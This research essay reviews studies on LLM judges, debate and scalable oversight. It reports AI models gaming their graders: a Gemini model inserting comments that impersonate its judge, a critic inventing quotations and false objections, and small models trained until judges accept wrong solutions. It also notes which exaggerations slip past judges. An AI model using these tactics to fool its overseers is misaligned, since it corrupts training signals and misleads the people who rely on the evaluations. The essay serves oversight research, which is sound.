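*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured errors about support directly by asking seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, before and after small edits. Some edits changed only features such as length or the order of clauses. Others, according to human annotators, changed the correct verdict, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins or by deleting "may".

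The researchers turned the judges' graded scores into verdicts, using cut-offs that kept each judge's verdicts the same after at least 90 percent of the harmless edits. On average, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have changed them. Consistency is weak evidence of good judgment here, since a judge that gave every claim the same verdict would be perfectly consistent. All seven judges were better at detecting that a claim had become broader than that it had become more certain, by 12 points on average. A debater who wanted to exaggerate would therefore be less likely to be caught dropping a "may" than replacing "this basin" with "all basins".

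The 31.9 percent figure depends on the cut-offs. Some judges may have lowered their score for an exaggerated claim without crossing the cut-off, and a looser stability requirement would have let more verdicts change. An overseer who acts only on verdicts would still miss cases where the score fell but the verdict stayed the same.

### How judges behave in debates

A judge also has to check what the critic says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose solutions a program can verify. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker judge labeled it correct or incorrect. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model also reviewed the solution and was free to agree or disagree. The researchers read samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often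 judges who reached the correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
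| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped three judges, mainly by making them accept fewer wrong solutions. The first of these gains shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The other two judges checked less when they had a critic, and tended to summarize its objection instead of testing it against the solution, so in effect they graded a text about the solution. But their critics were no better than they were at recognizing correct solutions, so they had little to gain from using the critiques. With only five pairs of models, the experiment can't establish whether poor critics or a lack of checking kept these two judges from benefiting.

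How a debater handles the other side's claims can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about four detective stories and choose the culprit. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, an early anchor or logical fallacies. The fallacies included the straw man, which misstates an opponent's claim, and begging the question, which offers the conclusion as its own support. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The estimate for fallacies alone was 7.1 points, but its interval ran from −3.9 to 18.0. The researchers kept only debates in which the tactic swayed at least one LLM judge, so the average effect is probably smaller.

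Debate can still help people. Carro and colleagues chose scientific topics on which about half of their participants began with the wrong belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while hearing from a single advocate made no clear difference. But with two options, random guessing would average 50 percent, so 57.6 percent is still a poor basis for a training signal.

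*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) studied how LLM judges handle questions with no agreed answer. Its ten datasets include moral dilemmas, matters of taste and political controversies. Five models answered the questions directly, judged prepared answers for each side, and judged three-round debates between two copies of one model. In each task, they could answer "neutral" or declare a tie. On controversial questions, the share of neutral verdicts was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when the models compared two answers than when they answered directly, and 35 to 75 points lower when they judged debates.

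A judge can reasonably choose a side on an open question, because one argument can still be better than the other. The researchers observed that judges rewarded good reasoning and presentation, and declared ties when both sides were well written. But if a training process uses the verdict to label which answer is right, it treats the side with the better-written argument as correct.

Radharapu and colleagues also varied which model debated and which one judged. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8 to 11 percent of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62 to 65 percent, whichever model was debating. These figures support the conclusion that the judge mostly determines how often debates end in a tie. They don't establish the researchers' broader conclusion, that judges keep their initial stance regardless of the debaters, because two judges with the same tie rate could favor opposite sides. Each debate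 was also between two copies of the same model, so a more persuasive model never faced a less persuasive one.

### Why optimization makes the errors worse

A grader can make many errors in measurement without much harm if they go in both directions. Suppose its score for an answer is the true quality plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 answers, the errors nearly cancel. But if a developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will average

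1.77 × √2 = 2.50,

where 1.77 is the expected maximum of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution. Only half of the 2.50 is quality. The other half is error, because selection favors answers that the grader happened to overrate.

Training goes further, because a model can learn what the grader overrates. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model maximizes its reward minus β times its divergence from the original model. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward. If a feature adds δ to the reward of any answer that has it, and nothing else differs, the odds of that feature are multiplied by

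exp(δ/β).

Suppose a confident tone adds 1 point to an answer's score, β is 0.25, and one answer in five is initially confident. The odds of a confident answer rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e⁴, or 13.6, so 93 percent of answers become confident. Features of a single text are especially easy to exploit in this way because a confident tone raises the score on every prompt, whereas the model has to work out a responsive answer for each question.

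In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) produced this effect with a single word. They trained a model so that its better answers tended to contain "AI", then had GPT-4.1 rank the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself. In otherwise similar pairs, it preferred the answer without "AI" 79.4 percent of the time. But "AI" appeared only in the preferred answer in 41.2 percent of the training pairs and only in the rejected answer in 0.1 percent. Bradley-Terry training rewards any feature that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, and the share of the model's answers containing "AI" rose from 19 to 100 percent. The researchers created the correlation deliberately, so the experiment shows how such a correlation affects training but not how often one arises.

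Debate is meant to counter such exploitation by rewarding a second model for exposing it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without a critic, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained them. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

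With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 with rewards based on the true answers. It also stayed near its peak, which matters more when nobody has the true answers needed to tell when to stop training.

But the critic earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, and it learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, long critiques won almost every debate. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to under fifty words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed the other model had misread the problem. Both tactics work only if the judge doesn't compare the critique with the text it describes.

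### Revising answers on a judge's advice

A system can also adapt to a grader's errors without training, by revising its answers in response to the grader's criticism. Kumar and colleagues tested this on instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on capital letters. Two open models wrote 1,080 responses, which together had to satisfy 1,664 requirements. Gemini 2.5 Flash criticized the responses, the original models revised them once, and the program checked the results. They ran similar tests on factual questions and arithmetic problems.

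| | Requirements satisfied | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After a blind judge's advice | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After an informed judge's advice | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After a bare request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After a true report of failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The blind judge saw the response without the instruction, the answer without its source, or the solution without the problem. On instructions, its advice did far more harm than a request to revise with no advice. After the blind judge's advice, the models repaired 90 failures but broke 331 satisfied requirements. After the bare request, they repaired 98 and broke 56. The judge had flagged 185 of the 331 as problems. For example, if a user asks for a reply without capital letters, a judge that can't see the request is likely to treat the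 missing capitals as a mistake. The models broke the other 146 while making changes for other reasons.

The damage from the blind judge's feedback grew over three rounds on 300 of the responses, as the share of satisfied requirements fell from 85.1 percent to 73.1, 70.6 and then 68.3 percent. The share rose to about 92.6 percent with an informed judge and to 89.9 percent with repeated requests to revise. Acting only on the blind judge's most severe complaint reduced the harm by about 60 percent.

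Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but many show it the user's request and leave out the rules in a separate system prompt. When Kumar and colleagues hid only the checkable requirements, the satisfied share still fell by 8 points, and two repeat runs gave nearly the same result.

The losses on the other two tasks are less certain. On factual questions, the blind judge saw the question but not the source, and its advice did about as much harm as asking for a revision without giving advice. On arithmetic, asking without advice did the most harm, making 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. A model can reread an instruction to check whether it complied, but a request to revise a finished calculation may suggest that the calculation is wrong.

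The judge also has to make good use of what it sees. When Gemini could see the arithmetic problem, the share of its complaints that were justified rose only from 14 to 20 percent, and about 12 percent of the solutions were wrong. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, blind advice again lowered all three scores, by 4 to 9 points, but informed advice raised them by 7 points on instructions, 16 on questions and 6 on arithmetic. On questions and arithmetic, Haiku's informed advice helped more than the true report, which said only that an answer was wrong.

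### Whether checking is easier than solving

The main reason to hope that weak judges can supervise strong systems is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Elasky and colleagues found evidence for this in all five pairs of models. The debaters solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems themselves but correctly judged 76 to 91 percent of solutions.

This comparison makes checking look easier than it was, because a checker that accepted every solution would be right about 60 to 74 percent of the time. The models beat that rate, so they must have caught some wrong solutions. The judges' results are better evidence. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 percent of the logic puzzles on its own, but with help from a much stronger critic, it judged solutions about as well as the critic did.

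A logic puzzle suits this argument because a judge can check a proposed rule against the worked examples. A judge can't test other relations this way. Kenton and colleagues point out that a mathematical solution with a flawed step may still reach the right answer, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. A judge can decide whether a quotation supports a claim without writing either one, but the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that judges often get this wrong.

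### Errors over many small checks

Another hope is to split a large judgment into small ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* explains that a critic can point to one part of an answer, so the judge only has to check a local claim. A judge that can't assess a whole report on Main Street may still be able to check whether one figure covers the street or the region.

The small checks have to be very reliable if the judge makes all of them. Suppose a report contains 20 sound steps, and the judge wrongly rejects a sound step 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole report passes is

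0.95²⁰ = 0.36.

Even with a 1 percent error rate, the judge would reject 18 percent of sound reports. Tolerating one or two failed steps would let more sound reports pass, but also more reports with a serious flaw. More checks also require more resources. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that open-ended text has too many relevant criteria to check them all in practice, and that checking only some leaves the assessment incomplete.

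A debate avoids most of these checks because the critic chooses one step to dispute. This helps if the critic looks for the worst flaw. But a critic trained to win will look for the step the judge is most likely to get wrong. In the example, there is a 64 percent chance that the judge would wrongly accept an objection to at least one of the 20 steps. A critic that could predict the judge's mistakes would dispute that step, so the judge would reject as many sound reports as if it had checked every step.

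A rebuttal gives the proposer a chance to correct such an error. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference, but their critics had not been trained against the judge and rarely invented objections. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic against a weakened judge, adding a rebuttal kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer and brought the model's accuracy close to its level with the stronger judge.

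Adding judges is less effective than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, averaging K judges reduces the error variance only as much as

K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

independent judges would. With ρ = 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number is worth more than two. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting gained little for this reason. In Carro and colleagues' study, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but no way of combining LLM judges improved their accuracy significantly.

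### Whether stronger judges would close the gap

Better models may make these errors rarer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested how reliable judges of different sizes remain when another model is trained to win their approval. A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to solve grade-school mathematics problems, with a fixed judge's approval as its reward. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. At the start of training, their cut-offs accepted 80 percent of correct solutions.

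| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Wrong solutions accepted after 100 steps | Model's accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% to 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% to 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 33% to 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 33% to 21% |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges were much harder to fool. But even the 7B judge came to accept nearly half of the wrong solutions once a model trained against it, up from 16 percent before training, and judges of similar size from other families did worse. The 7B judge accepted one solution from a slightly larger model in which only the last step was wrong, giving 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. Its error rate before training would have been a poor guide to how it performed afterward.

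All of these judges are small by current standards, and the performance of stronger ones is harder to predict than their size suggests. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. More capable judges may also share mistakes. When *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* repeated its comparison with more expensive LLMs, the median verdict of three judges was the same wrong answer on 82 of 83 confident errors by the specialized grader.

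A better judge may not be enough if the system it supervises improves just as quickly. Wang tried to find out whether the depth of exploitation depends on the judge's own skill or on the gap between judge and model. It followed the judge's skill more closely. If that holds, improving the judge would help even as models improve. But twelve combinations of judge and model were too few to separate the two explanations. In all but one, the judge was at least as large as the model, and the one smaller judge solved the problems about as well as the model did. None tested a judge much weaker than the system it supervises, which is the case scalable oversight has to handle.
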